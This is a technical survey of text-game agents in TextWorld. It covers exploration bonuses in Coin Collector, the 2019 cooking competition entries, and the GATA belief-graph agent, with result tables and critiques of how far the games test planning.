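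On a map it has practised, an agent can avoid this by memorising the right exit for each named room, but that does not help in a house it has never seen.

Yuan and colleagues therefore added the previous command to the input of even their simplest agent. This is enough for a corridor, because an agent that has just gone east should not go back west, and in easy mode there is only one other exit. Dead ends are harder because the agent also needs to know which exits it has already tried.

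Their second agent has a recurrent memory for this purpose. At each turn, the part of the network that scores commands receives a representation of the current text and a list of numbers from the previous turn, then updates the numbers and passes them to the next turn. Training determines what the numbers represent, so if it helps to remember that the north exit was a dead end, they can in principle come to record that. In practice, Yuan and colleagues trained the agent on stretches of eight turns and used the first four only to fill the memory, which limited how far back it could learn to remember.

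Yuan and colleagues also describe, before their results, a way to solve these maps with almost no memory. The agent follows the wall by taking the next exit clockwise from the one it came in by. On a map without loops, this eventually leads through every room. The agent needs to remember only its last command, because if it has just gone north, it must have come in from the south. Going anti-clockwise works equally well.

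### Rewards for seeing new rooms

Memory doesn't help if the agent never finds the coin. To encourage exploration, Yuan and colleagues gave the agent extra reward during training for reaching unfamiliar places. They compared two versions of this bonus. In both, o is the text the agent has just seen, n(o) is the number of times it has seen that text, and β is the size of the bonus, set to 1.

The cumulative bonus counts over the whole of training:

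r⁺(o) = β · n(o)^(−1/3)

The agent earns a bonus of 1 the first time it sees a room, 0.5 the eighth time and 0.1 the thousandth time. This is a variant of an established method. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard bonus as 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. It describes this bonus as nearly optimal for balancing exploration with using what the agent already knows, at least when there are few enough states to list in a table.

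The episodic bonus starts counting afresh in every game the agent plays:

r⁺⁺(o) = β if n(o) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The agent earns a bonus of 1 for each room it enters for the first time in that run and nothing for going back. This bonus never shrinks, so even on its ten-thousandth practice run the agent still gains by entering rooms it hasn't yet visited in that run. The cumulative bonus shrinks towards zero as the rooms become familiar, leaving the coin as the agent's only incentive.

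Discounting keeps the episodic bonus from teaching the agent to visit every dead end, even though a dead end is also a new room and earns as much reward as the coin. Yuan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 with both bonuses. With that factor, walking straight along a very long path is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. Stepping into a dead end first earns 1, then 0 on the way back, and then the value of the straight path two turns late, for a total of 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. An agent that knows the way should therefore go straight.

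Yuan and colleagues counted visits to states rather than pairs of state and command, because most commands do nothing and counting pairs would have rewarded the agent for typing every invalid command once. Their bonus requires no privileged information because it depends only on text the agent has seen, whereas TextWorld's engine uses a winning solution to compute its intermediate reward.

However, the method is closely tied to Coin Collector, where counting texts amounts to counting rooms only because the rooms never change. In Treasure Hunter, the player can carry a key into another room and drop it there, which changes that room's description, so counting texts would reward the agent for moving objects around. Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games*, therefore limit the method to games with very few states and commands. Osborne,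 Nõmm and Freitas (2021) object in *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that it replaces a wider understanding of the setting with a search for unseen states. That is fair, but such a search is all the agent needs in Coin Collector.

### Results on familiar and unseen maps

Yuan and colleagues first trained agents on one map at a time. Without a bonus, neither the simple agent nor the recurrent one learned even the easy maps. The cumulative bonus helped somewhat, but less as the maps got harder. The episodic bonus kept helping on the harder maps, where recurrent memory also made a large difference.

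The researchers then tested agents on maps they had never seen. The training sets contained 1, 2, 5, 10, 30, 50, 100 or 500 games, all at level 10. Each test used ten new games at each of levels 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30. These games shared no descriptions or solutions with the training games, and the bonus was switched off. In easy mode, agents that had trained on more games did better on new maps. After 500 games, both the simple and the recurrent agent solved nearly all the level-30 maps, which are three times as long as any they had trained on. Recurrent agents needed fewer games to generalise.

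In hard mode every agent could memorise 500 training games, but their scores on new maps eventually fell while their training scores kept rising. Yuan and colleagues therefore set aside ten further games and used them to pick the point in training when each agent performed best. Surprisingly, the simple agent with the episodic bonus and no recurrent memory did best, and was close to perfect on new hard maps. When the researchers looked at its commands in pairs, they found that it had learned to follow the wall by always trying exits in anti-clockwise order, except when backing out of a dead end.

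This is a general strategy that will solve any hard map given enough turns. The score alone would not have shown that the agent used it, because an agent that remembered which exits it had tried could have scored just as well.

Toledo, Buys and Shock (2023) reran the experiment in *Policy-based Reinforcement Learning for Generalisation in Interactive Text-based Environments* and had trouble matching the earlier results. They could not reproduce the hard-mode results with the original code, so they left that mode out. On easy and medium maps, agents trained on 1 or 10 games failed on new ones. They also compared the 2018 agent with one that learns a probability for each word of a command and samples its commands from those probabilities. On easy maps, the newer agent did about as well after 100 training games as the older agent did at its best after 500, and it didn't lose its ability to generalise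 when training went on for too long. On medium maps, it learned nothing from 500 games at a discount factor of 0.5. When they raised the discount factor to 0.9, it beat the older agent at every level.

Drawing commands at random also protects an agent from the loops described above. If it takes the right exit only one time in ten, it will leave the room after ten tries on average. Toledo and colleagues saw agents of the older type get stuck while exploring in another set of TextWorld games, and they suspect this happened because the agents always chose the top-rated command.

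In *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games* (2022), Chen, Dai and colleagues trained agents on 100 games and tested them on 20 new ones, for both Coin Collector and Treasure Hunter. They varied the part of the network that reads the text and used no hand-written rules. Two of their designs learned to solve the training games of both kinds, but scores on new games were generally below 0.4 out of 1, and an agent's training score did not reliably predict its score on new games. The study used low difficulty levels, so the maps were not especially long.

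In these experiments, a few hundred maps could be enough to teach a small network to search a simple house, but the outcome depended heavily on training details. A high score on the training maps was almost no evidence that the network could search.

Training was also slow. Madotto and colleagues measured how many turns it took to find the coin in ten hard games at level 30, where the shortest possible route was 30 steps. The two agents with the episodic bonus needed about 510,000 and 550,000 turns, and their routes took 42 and 39 steps. Go-Explore needed 205,000 turns and found the 30-step route every time. This algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores at random from there, so it doesn't repeat the random walk from the start. But it only finds a route through one particular map and learns nothing about how to search another. Language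 models did not need this training, but an early one, GPT-4o, found the coin only once in 20 attempts in *BALROG* (2024), on 40-room maps with a 20-step path.

### What the two games leave out

Coin Collector tests only exploration and memory of places. Until the end of the game, nothing changes except the player's position, so the agent only needs to track which rooms it has visited and which exits it has tried. The goal is the same in every game, so the agent doesn't have to remember it. Treasure Hunter adds a goal that varies from game to game, and its harder modes require some planning because the agent must find a key before it can open a locked door.

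The maps also differ. Coin Collector's have no loops, which is why following the wall works. Treasure Hunter uses TextWorld's ordinary random maps, which can have loops, so an agent that follows the wall may circle the same rooms until its turns run out without reaching the target's room. Yuan and colleagues left maps with loops to future work. An agent that scores perfectly on Coin Collector may therefore be unable to search an ordinary TextWorld map.

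Both games also end as soon as the agent picks up one object, so it doesn't need to keep track of what it has collected or decide what to fetch next. Doors and containers can open, but the object the agent is looking for doesn't change, and the agent only has to pick it up.

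## The 2019 cooking competition: many subgoals, little planning

To cook a meal, the player has to collect several objects, change some of them and avoid spoiling any. Treasure Hunter and Coin Collector leave out much of this. Microsoft Research built a public competition, First TextWorld Problems, around the cooking task. Teams trained agents on thousands of generated cooking games, and Microsoft scored the agents on games the teams had never seen. When the competition launched, the organisers wrote in Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems* (2018) that a simple cooking task was still very difficult for AI. Microsoft Research's *Call for Participation* listed long-term memory and planning among the skills that text games require.

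### The recipe and its subgoals

Every game opens with the same message, which says that the player is hungry and should check the cookbook in the kitchen, cook the recipe and enjoy the meal. The player starts in a random room, possibly some distance from the kitchen. The cookbook lists the ingredients and the directions, such as "slice the carrot" and "fry the carrot". The player collects the ingredients from around the house, cuts and cooks them, returns to the kitchen, and types "prepare meal" and then "eat meal".

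TextWorld's source code for generating these games defines what each recipe direction means. Frying needs the stove, roasting needs the oven, and grilling needs the barbecue in the backyard. Slicing, chopping and dicing are different cuts, and all need the knife. The command "prepare meal" works only in the kitchen.

Suppose the recipe needs a carrot, sliced and fried, and a potato, diced and roasted. Each step below depends on the steps joined to it on its left:

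```
read cookbook ─┬─ take carrot ─┬─ slice carrot ─┬─ prepare meal ── eat meal
               │               └─ fry carrot ───┤
               └─ take potato ─┬─ dice potato ──┤
                               └─ roast potato ─┘
```

The player has to take an ingredient before cutting or cooking it, and has to finish both ingredients before preparing the meal. The other steps can come in any order. The player can start with either the carrot or the potato, or alternate between them, and can fry the carrot before or after slicing it. TextWorld's code prints directions that put cutting before cooking, but its sample solution cooks everything before cutting anything.

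Each ingredient has three steps, which can come in two orders (take, cut, cook or take, cook, cut). There are 20 ways to interleave the steps for two ingredients, so the six steps have 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 valid orders, all equally good. With three such ingredients, there are 13,440.

Reading the cookbook is a special case because the engine does not require it. A player could guess and pick up the carrot, and needs the cookbook only to find out which foods and directions count.

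### Points, and ways to lose them

The player earns one point for each recipe ingredient picked up, one for each cut and each cooking step that an ingredient still needs, one for preparing the meal and one for eating it. The maximum is therefore

(ingredients to fetch) + (cuts) + (cooking steps) + 2.

For the carrot and the potato, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 points. Finding the kitchen, reading the cookbook and opening the fridge earn no points.

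Most games in the competition were worth less than 8 points. Yin and May (2019), in *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House*, list the total maximum score for each difficulty level, and these totals average about 4.1 points per game. Two points were always for preparing and eating the meal, so an average game had about two other scoring steps. Some ingredients started in the player's inventory, and others had already been cut or cooked.

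A player can also lose by cooking an ingredient that is already cooked. *LeDeepChef* (Adolphs and Hofmann, 2019) includes a short game in which the directions are to slice a red hot pepper, fry it and prepare the meal. The pepper on the kitchen counter is already "a sliced fried red hot pepper", so a player who follows the directions exactly and fries it again will burn it and lose the game. The correct solution, worth three points, is to take the pepper, prepare the meal and eat it.

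TextWorld's code shows that this is a regular feature of the games. If a game's settings leave out cooking, the generator creates the ingredients already cooked as the recipe requires, but still includes the cooking directions. In all such games, the player must compare each direction with the ingredient's current condition.

The player also loses for cooking an ingredient the wrong way (roasting a carrot that should be fried, for example), cutting it the wrong way, or eating it before the meal is ready. The generator also places similar foods next to the real ingredients. For each one, it looks for a food that shares the ingredient's first word and another that shares its last word. In Adolphs and Hofmann's game, for example, the counter holds a red apple and a yellow bell pepper as well as the red hot pepper.

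These traps need careful reading but not much memory. An ingredient's condition is part of its name, so the command "inventory" shows at any time whether the player is carrying a raw pepper or a fried one. Players still have to remember the recipe, the map, and where they saw ingredients before knowing they needed them.

### How the competition worked

The competition ran from January to June 2019, and 16 teams took part actively, according to Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems, the competition* (2019). There were three sets of games:

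- 4,440 training games, which anyone could download.
- 222 validation games, which Microsoft kept. Teams could submit agents during the competition to see how well they did on these.
- 514 test games, also hidden. Microsoft ran each team's best agent on them once the competition had closed.

The training games came in 222 types with 20 games each. A type is a combination of settings, such as a nine-room house with closed doors and containers and a recipe whose three ingredients the player must find. Houses had 1, 6, 9 or 12 rooms. The launch announcement mentioned locked doors, but the generator never locks doors, so the player has no keys to find.

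Microsoft tried to keep agents from succeeding by memorisation, so the layout, the recipe and the positions of the ingredients changed from game to game. According to TextWorld's *The Cooking Game*, the test games also included foods that never appear in training, and training foods with preparations that the agent had not seen for them. An agent that had learned to fry carrots might have to grill them, or fry a food it had never encountered.

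Each agent played every test game 10 times, with up to 100 commands per run. Microsoft reported the points earned as a share of the maximum.

Agents could request extra information from the engine, but this reduced their score. Room descriptions and the inventory had a handicap of 1, command templates 2 and the full list of admissible commands 5. An agent's highest handicap alone determined the multiplier applied to its score, which was 0.77 for a handicap of 2. An agent that requested command templates could therefore also get room descriptions and the inventory without a further reduction.

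### Lima's agent

Pedro Lima, a data scientist at the Portuguese consulting company Cognitiva, won with 91.9% of the points, or 70.8% after the penalty. His notes on the winning solution, *First TextWorld Challenge*, describe an agent that relies on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Lima trained BERT further to label words and to judge whether two pieces of text belong together.

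On each turn the agent goes through these steps:

1. It requests the room description and the inventory and joins them to the recipe in one text, with the number of carried items at the front. Lima added the number because some games limit how much the player can carry. Until the agent has found the cookbook, the recipe part reads "missing recipe".
2. One BERT model tags the entities in the text. It labels "banana" as food, "fridge" as a container, "knife" as a movable object, and so on.
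3. The agent fills in command templates with these entities. TextWorld has 31 templates for the cooking games, such as "cook {f} with {stove}", where {f} stands for any food. If the agent is carrying a carrot and a potato, this template gives two commands.
4. A second BERT model reads the state text together with each command and estimates the probability that the command is the right one.
5. The agent adjusts these probabilities according to how often it has already tried each command in the same state, and issues the command with the highest result.

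Lima trained the second model on the winning sequence of commands that TextWorld supplies for each training game. At each step, he used the correct command as a positive example and up to eight other admissible commands as negative ones. He first rearranged the sequences so that they began with finding the cookbook, which taught the model to keep walking until it found the recipe and to handle food only afterwards. He also added invented names, such as "pumpkin" and "metal door", to the entity tagger's training text to prepare it for unfamiliar objects.

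The agent learned by imitating solved games rather than from its own score, although the organisers had presented the competition as a problem for reinforcement learning.

The adjustment in step 5 keeps the agent from walking in circles, as agents without memory did in Coin Collector. Lima used a variant of UCB1, a standard formula for choosing among options of uncertain value. UCB1 ranks option j by

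x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln N / nⱼ),

where x̄ⱼ is the option's estimated value, nⱼ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the number of tries in total. An option that the agent has tried four times gets half the bonus of one that it has tried once. In a hallway where "go north" has led nowhere useful, the other exits soon overtake it.

Lima added two rules by hand. When the agent enters a room with more than one exit, it counts the way back as already tried, so it doesn't immediately turn back. If a command ends a game early, the agent remembers the command and the state, and avoids that combination for the rest of its ten runs.

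Under the second rule, an agent that burns the pepper in its first run can still win the other nine, so it loses at most a tenth of that game's points for a fatal mistake that it makes only once. The 91.9% therefore includes some learning about each test game and is probably a little higher than the agent would have scored on its first attempts alone.

Apart from these counts and the recipe, the agent has no memory. If it passes a carrot before it has read the cookbook, it has no record of where the carrot was and has to come across it again. (A later agent, GATA, keeps a graph of the world that can hold such facts.)

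### LeDeepChef and the value of a short list

Adolphs and Hofmann, of ETH Zurich, came second with an agent called LeDeepChef. It earned 85.6% of the points, or 65.9% after the same penalty as Lima's. Unlike Lima, they used reinforcement learning, specifically the actor-critic method. The network has an actor, which gives each available command a probability, and a critic, which estimates how many more points the agent will earn. Training makes a command more likely in a given situation if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. A recurrent memory carries information from turn to turn, and the agent also reads a list of its last ten commands and of the rooms it has visited.

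Much of LeDeepChef's success comes from processing done before the actor chooses a command. A separate recipe module takes each direction together with the inventory and predicts whether the player still has to carry out the direction. Given the direction "fry the red hot pepper" and the inventory item "a sliced fried red hot pepper", it should predict no. The agent needs this prediction to avoid the trap. Adolphs and Hofmann trained the module on example recipes and widened its vocabulary with popular foods from Freebase, a public database.

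The agent then builds a short list of commands from the module's answers:

- Cutting and cooking commands appear only if the recipe still needs them, the ingredient is in the inventory, and the right appliance or tool is in the room.
- "Take all required ingredients from here" stands for however many "take" commands the room calls for, and "drop unnecessary items" works the same way. Adolphs and Hofmann call these high-level commands.
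- "Prepare meal" appears only in the kitchen and only when the module finds nothing left to do. "Eat meal" appears only when the player has the meal.
- A second module, the navigator, reads the room description and supplies the exits and any closed doors.

Adolphs and Hofmann chose the questions that the modules learn to answer, and the list built from those answers contains most of the diagram above. If the recipe module makes no mistakes, the actor cannot burn an ingredient or prepare the meal too early. It only has to choose among useful steps and decide where to walk.

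Adolphs and Hofmann measured how much such a list is worth by giving different lists to simpler agents. Two of these were established reinforcement learners, LSTM-DQN, which picks a verb and an object separately, and DRRN, which scores each command on a list. The results on the 514 test games were as follows:

| Agent | What it chooses from | Points | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | verbs and objects | 0.0% | 98.9 |
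| LSTM-DQN | verbs and objects | 1.0% | 99.3 |
| Random | admissible commands | 12.8% | 50.1 |
| DRRN | admissible commands | 13.2% | 50.2 |
| Random | LeDeepChef's list, without grouping | 39.6% | 95.8 |
| DRRN | LeDeepChef's list, without grouping | 44.1% | 92.2 |
| LeDeepChef | its own list, with grouping | 69.3% | 43.9 |

An agent that chooses at random from LeDeepChef's short list of commands scores three times as many points as a trained DRRN agent choosing from the admissible commands. This is probably because the list removes most of the ways to lose, and with them much of the need to track the condition of the food. When a random agent chooses from the admissible commands, the game ends after 50 steps on average, mostly because the agent ruins an ingredient. When it chooses from the list, it nearly always reaches the step limit.

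Adolphs and Hofmann's 69.3% in the table is an average over ten runs with different random seeds, well below the 85.6% that their competition entry scored. *Interactive language learning* (Petrache, Rebedea and Trăușan-Matu, 2020) compares it with Lima's 70.8%, which makes the two agents look almost equal. But 70.8% is Lima's score after a penalty, while the 69.3% has no penalty in it. Without the penalty, Lima scored 91.9% in the competition, and Adolphs and Hofmann scored 85.6%.

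### Learning to cook in stages

Yin and May, at the University of Southern California, wanted to know whether an agent would learn better if it began with easy recipes. They sorted the public games into six tiers and trained a version of DRRN on one tier after another, starting with one ingredient in one room. At the end they trained it on all the games together. For comparison, they trained the same network on all tiers at once from the beginning. They tested both on two sets of 222 games that they had held back, and their agents chose from the admissible commands. The scores are percentages of the maximum, with the two test sets separated by a slash:

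| Tier | Ingredients | Rooms | All tiers at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 53 / 53 | 75 / 70 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 57 / 54 | 61 / 71 |
| 4 | up to 3 | 6 | 55 / 57 | 68 / 69 |
| 5 | up to 3 | 9 | 40 / 55 | 64 / 63 |
| 6 | up to 3 | 12 | 36 / 41 | 46 / 43 |
| All | | | 50 / 54 | 64 / 64 |

Training in stages helped in every tier, but the game still became much harder with a second ingredient, even though everything was in one room. The agent's score fell by 21 points on one test set and 30 on the other. Moving from three ingredients in one room to a six-room house caused no such drop, partly because many of the six-room games have shorter recipes. Yin and May attribute the trouble with two and three ingredients to minor confusion between ingredients, which more training in those tiers did not resolve.

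Another experiment tested how much it helps to know the map. One version of the agent saw the destination in each movement command, as in "go east to hallway". To learn the destinations in an unfamiliar house, it used up to 50 of its 100 commands wandering. This version scored 55 and 58. A version that chose only whether to walk, and then picked the direction at random, scored 55 and 57. Knowing the destinations did help in the twelve-room houses, but only by three or four points.

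A common way to keep an agent out of loops is to make it choose at random 5% of the time. In Yin and May's last experiment, this lowered the score from 64 to 63 on both sets, because the games leave little room for error and a random command may cook something that the agent has already cooked. LinUCB, a more careful method, raised the scores to 72 and 68. Like Lima's adjustment, it favours commands that the agent has rarely tried in similar situations.

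These figures are not comparable with the competition's. Yin and May took their test games from the public training set, so the test foods came from the same pool as the training foods. Osborne and colleagues note that results on these games are generally hard to compare because researchers split the games differently.

In a follow-up, *Zero-Shot Learning of Text Adventure Games with Sentence-Level Semantics*, Yin and May (2020) gave a network a second task during training, judging whether two histories of play had led to the same state. It scored 57 and 59 on the cooking games. On 208 treasure-hunting games it had not trained on, it scored 42, while an ordinary network scored 24. Yin and May counted two states as the same if the room description and inventory matched, which, as they acknowledge, ignores any object out of sight. This encourages the network to overlook whether the player has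 already seen the key in another room, which is what matters in Côté and colleagues' example of the blue chest.

### How much planning the games need

After the competition, Microsoft Research concluded that the games "do not require significant or complex long-term planning", because the winning agent succeeded despite what they considered a clearly limited capacity for state tracking, reasoning and planning. They thought the language model and the templates had narrowed the search enough for the agent to stumble on a simple strategy that worked in general, and they blamed this on the games rather than the agents.

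The inference is sound because Lima's agent judges one command at a time, without working out what a series of commands would lead to, and still missed only 8.1% of the points. Abilities that such an agent lacks can account for no more than that share. Some planning may have gone into the solutions it learned from, but habits copied from those solutions work in a new house only if the new problem has the same structure as the old ones, which leaves the player little to plan.

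The diagram of subgoals supports the same conclusion without relying on any particular agent. A player who never looks ahead could do any step the recipe still needs that is possible in the current room, and otherwise walk on. The steps for the carrot and the potato have 80 valid orders, so this player can hardly choose a wrong one. Taking the potato never makes it harder to slice the carrot, and frying the carrot uses up nothing that the potato needs. A player can recognize every fatal mistake one step ahead from the recipe and the name of the food.

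The step budget doesn't force the player to plan an efficient route either. A player can search a twelve-room house and return to the start in 22 moves by walking each connection once in each direction, so two complete tours take 44. A three-ingredient recipe needs about 14 commands besides walking, including those for the cookbook, the knife and the meal. That leaves about 40 commands for doors, containers and a trip to the barbecue.

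The exception is the limit on what the player can carry. In games with this setting, a player who needs to hold two or three ingredients has exactly that many inventory slots. A player carrying the carrot and the potato has no room for the knife, and has to drop the potato, take the knife, slice the carrot, drop the knife and pick the potato up again. Dropping the potato undoes progress, so the rule of always doing the next useful thing fails. This takes real planning, but only over five commands in one room, and the same method works in every game.

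Exploration better describes what remains difficult. In *Eye of the Beholder*, Murugesan, Chaudhury and Talamadupula (2021) gave agents pictures of the scenes in several sets of text games. The pictures helped in games that depend on knowing where household objects belong, but not in the competition's games. The researchers attribute this to the cooking task being more about exploration than about relations between objects.

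Lima called the games very simple and saw "a large gap" between them and real ones. He hoped for a second competition with more kinds of goals and objects that was still easy enough for agents to finish some of the games. The organisers replied that TextWorld could generate more demanding games and that they would consider it. A harder recipe would need steps that interfere with each other, such as two dishes that both need the only egg. The cooking games that language models now play, like those in the competition, still let the player handle each ingredient separately.

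## GATA: an agent that keeps a graph of the world

Lima's winning agent in the cooking competition kept no record of the house. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced an agent that does, the Graph Aided Transformer Agent, or GATA. An earlier TextWorld agent, described in *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2018), also had a graph, but it was filled using general text-extraction software and a few hand-written rules. GATA learns to build its graph from the games' text.

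### What the graph holds

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, joined by labelled arrows, called edges. GATA's nodes are the player, the rooms, the objects, and conditions such as "open" or "fried". Each edge states a relation, so "carrot, in, fridge" is one edge and "fridge, is, open" is another. TextWorld's own list of facts has nearly the same form, but those facts are always correct. The agent has to infer its graph from what it reads and may get it wrong, so Adhikari and colleagues call it a belief graph.

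GATA starts with a vocabulary of 99 nodes and 10 relations and has to learn which relations hold. For every relation and every ordered pair of nodes, it keeps a number between −1 and 1 that represents the strength of the connection. This gives 10 × 99 × 99 = 98,010 numbers, which are hard for a person to interpret.

### One update, step by step

Adhikari and colleagues also built a variant, GATA-GTP, whose graph is a plain list of facts and is much easier to follow. After each command, it writes edits of two kinds: add(x, y, r) draws an edge with the relation r from x to y, and delete(x, y, r) removes that edge. Suppose the player is in a kitchen with an open fridge, takes a carrot from it and walks east into a hallway:

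| Command | Edits | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | player at kitchen; fridge in kitchen; fridge is open; carrot in fridge |
| take carrot from fridge | add(carrot, player, in), delete(carrot, fridge, in) | player at kitchen; fridge in kitchen; fridge is open; carrot in player |
| go east | add(player, hallway, at), add(hallway, kitchen, east of), delete(player, kitchen, at) | player at hallway; hallway east of kitchen; fridge in kitchen; fridge is open; carrot in player |

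If the hallway contains a bench, the agent adds that too. The hallway's description mentions neither the carrot nor the fridge, but the graph still has both. The agent doesn't need to update the carrot's location when it walks, because the graph links the carrot to the player and not to a room. If the recipe calls for something else from the fridge, the agent can look up where the fridge is and how to get back to it.

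If the agent forgets delete(carrot, fridge, in), its graph puts the carrot in two places at once, and nothing in the hallway's text will correct the mistake. *Constructing Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Interactive Text-based Games* (Yu, 2023) measured how quickly such mistakes add up, using the F1 score, which is 1 if the agent records everything it should and nothing else. When the updater received the correct graph before every step, its edits scored 0.969. When it started from an empty graph and built on its own edits, its final graph scored only 0.782. Yu then built an updater that puts a time on each edit and applies it before writing the next one. This version did worse on single steps (0.916) but better over whole runs (0.849), so accuracy on one step is a poor guide to how well an agent tracks state over many.

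### How GATA learns to update its graph

GATA itself uses no written edits. At turn t, it combines the previous graph G, the new text O and the previous command A into a summary of what has changed, Δg. It merges this summary into a running memory, h, and computes the new graph from that memory:

Δgₜ = f(Gₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Aₜ₋₁)

hₜ = RNN(Δgₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Gₜ = d(hₜ)

Here f and d are small neural networks, and RNN is a recurrent network like the one some Coin Collector agents used as memory. GATA's graph is therefore a recurrent memory arranged as a grid of relations, as Adhikari and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that it recovers from errors more easily than a list of facts, in which each edge is either present or missing.

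They train the updater before the agent plays for points, on text from the cooking competition's games. To collect the text, they follow each game's winning commands and add random detours. They tried two training tasks, neither of which requires anyone to supply a correct graph:

- **Rebuilding the text.** A second network sees only the graph and the last command and has to write out the game's reply. If the graph has lost the carrot, the network has no good reason to mention one.
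- **Spotting the real text.** The network sees the graph with either the true reply or a reply taken at random from elsewhere, and has to judge which it is. It got 97% right, but this task is easier, since a graph that recorded little more than the current room would often be enough.

One example of rebuilt text shows some of what the graph keeps and loses. The real kitchen had a chicken wing, a chicken leg and some cheese in the fridge, a cookbook on the table, a potato and a knife on the counter, an onion on the floor, and exits to the north, east and west. The rebuilt kitchen had the chicken leg in the fridge, but the knife was on the table, the cookbook was on the counter, and the onion and two of the exits were missing.

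Adhikari and colleagues also tested whether a very simple classifier could read relations out of the graph. For pairs of nodes that really were related, it named the relation correctly 70% of the time when the updater had trained on rebuilding text, and 65% when it had trained on spotting the real text. It got 61% from the memory of an ordinary recurrent network trained to rebuild the same text, and 97% from a correct graph. So the graph format preserved somewhat more than ordinary memory did, but it was still missing a good deal. (With language models, researchers can simply ask the agent what it knows, as *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* does with TextWorld games.)

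### How the graph feeds the choice of command

Once the updater is trained, Adhikari and colleagues freeze it and train the part that picks commands. This part has four components:

1. A graph network mixes the numbers that describe each node with those of the nodes connected to it, and repeats this six times. The description of the carrot can then reflect that the player is holding it.
2. A text network encodes the game's latest reply and each admissible command.
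3. An attention mechanism matches words in the reply with nodes in the graph, so that objects in the current room get more weight.
4. A scoring network rates each admissible command, and the agent issues the one with the highest rating.

The agent learns these ratings by trial and error over 100,000 practice games of at most 50 commands each. Unlike a human player, GATA gets a list of the admissible commands and a vocabulary that covers everything that can appear in the games.

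### The experiment

Adhikari and colleagues generated cooking games at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Ingredients | Rooms | Work on each ingredient | Maximum points | Admissible commands, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | cut | 4 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | cut and cook | 5 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | none | 3 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | cut and cook | 11 | 28.4 |

Level 5 mixes the other four. At each level, the agents trained on either 20 or 100 games, and Adhikari and colleagues tested them on 20 new games (80 at level 5).

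They compared GATA with three agents that have no graph. One reads only the latest text, another adds a recurrent memory, and the last also gets the bonus for unfamiliar observations from Coin Collector. At the other extreme, they gave an agent the true graph, taken directly from TextWorld at every turn. The table shows test scores as percentages of the maximum, after 20 and 100 training games. The GATA rows are the versions with the best average results, which also read the game's text:

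| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest text only | 66.2 / 62.5 | 26.0 / 32.0 | 16.7 / 38.3 | 18.2 / 17.7 | 27.9 / 34.6 |
| Text and recurrent memory | 62.5 / 58.8 | 32.0 / 31.0 | 28.3 / 36.7 | 12.7 / 21.4 | 26.5 / 27.4 |
| Text, memory and bonus | 65.0 / 58.8 | 30.0 / 33.0 | 35.0 / 33.3 | 11.8 / 19.5 | 18.3 / 30.6 |
| GATA | 68.8 / 62.5 | 33.0 / 33.0 | 41.7 / 46.7 | 17.7 / 25.9 | 27.0 / 33.4 |
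| GATA-GTP (list of facts) | 65.0 / 62.5 | 32.0 / 32.0 | 41.7 / 51.7 | 12.3 / 21.8 | 23.5 / 23.5 |
| True graph | 48.7 / 95.0 | 61.0 / 95.0 | 46.7 / 70.0 | 23.6 / 37.3 | 28.9 / 52.8 |

Adhikari and colleagues report that GATA beat the text-only agent by 24.2% on average. This is the mean of ten relative gains, and one of them contributes 15 of the 24.2 points. At level 3 with 20 training games, GATA scored 41.7 against 16.7, a gain of 150%. The other versions of GATA averaged gains of between 5% and 20%. The test sets were also small. The 20 games at level 2 have 100 points in total, so GATA's lead of 33 to 32 after 100 training games is one point in one game.

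GATA's advantage was clearest at level 3, where the player has to search nine rooms and a map should help. The graph made little difference at levels 1 and 2, where everything is in one room.

### What the gap to the true graph shows

With 100 training games, the average over the five levels was 37 for the text-only agent, 40 for GATA and 70 for the agent with the true graph. Adhikari and colleagues took this as evidence that an accurate record of the world helps a great deal, and suggested that researchers look for better ways to learn one.

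However, the 30-point gap between GATA and the true graph reflects more than state tracking. The true graph includes things the player has not seen, such as the contents of a closed fridge or a room at the far end of the house, which even a perfect state tracker would lack. At level 3, the true graph removes the need to search. TextWorld can also produce a graph of only what the player has seen so far. Adhikari and colleagues used such graphs to train GATA-GTP's updater, but they report no agent that played with them. Such an agent would have shown how much of the gap comes from poor tracking and how much from not having seen everything yet.

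Levels 1 and 2 have only one room to search, but an agent still can't score 95% there without learning from the recipe whether to slice, chop or dice. The true graph describes the complete state of the game, so an agent that gets it probably has the recipe from the first turn, while GATA has to open the cookbook.

The agent with the true graph didn't have to remember or discover anything, so its remaining errors came from choosing the wrong commands. After 100 training games, it missed 5% of the points at levels 1 and 2, 30% at level 3 and 63% at level 4. Poor planning could account for at most these losses, but there are other explanations. At level 3, the agent scored 99% on its training games but only 70% on new ones, so it had learned the training houses better than it had learned to find its way in a new one. At level 4, it never scored above 39%, even on its training games.

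GATA's results also depended heavily on details of training. The level 4 score ranged from 32 to 54 depending on how the graph network was prepared. In one version, adding the game's text to the true graph cut the level 2 score from 90 to 56, although the text contained nothing false. Since the cooking games require so little planning, the remaining errors probably reflect the training method more than the agent's ability to plan.

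### Agents that ignore the recipe

Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, asked whether GATA used the recipe at all. They trained the list-of-facts version on levels 1 and 2, and it opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games.

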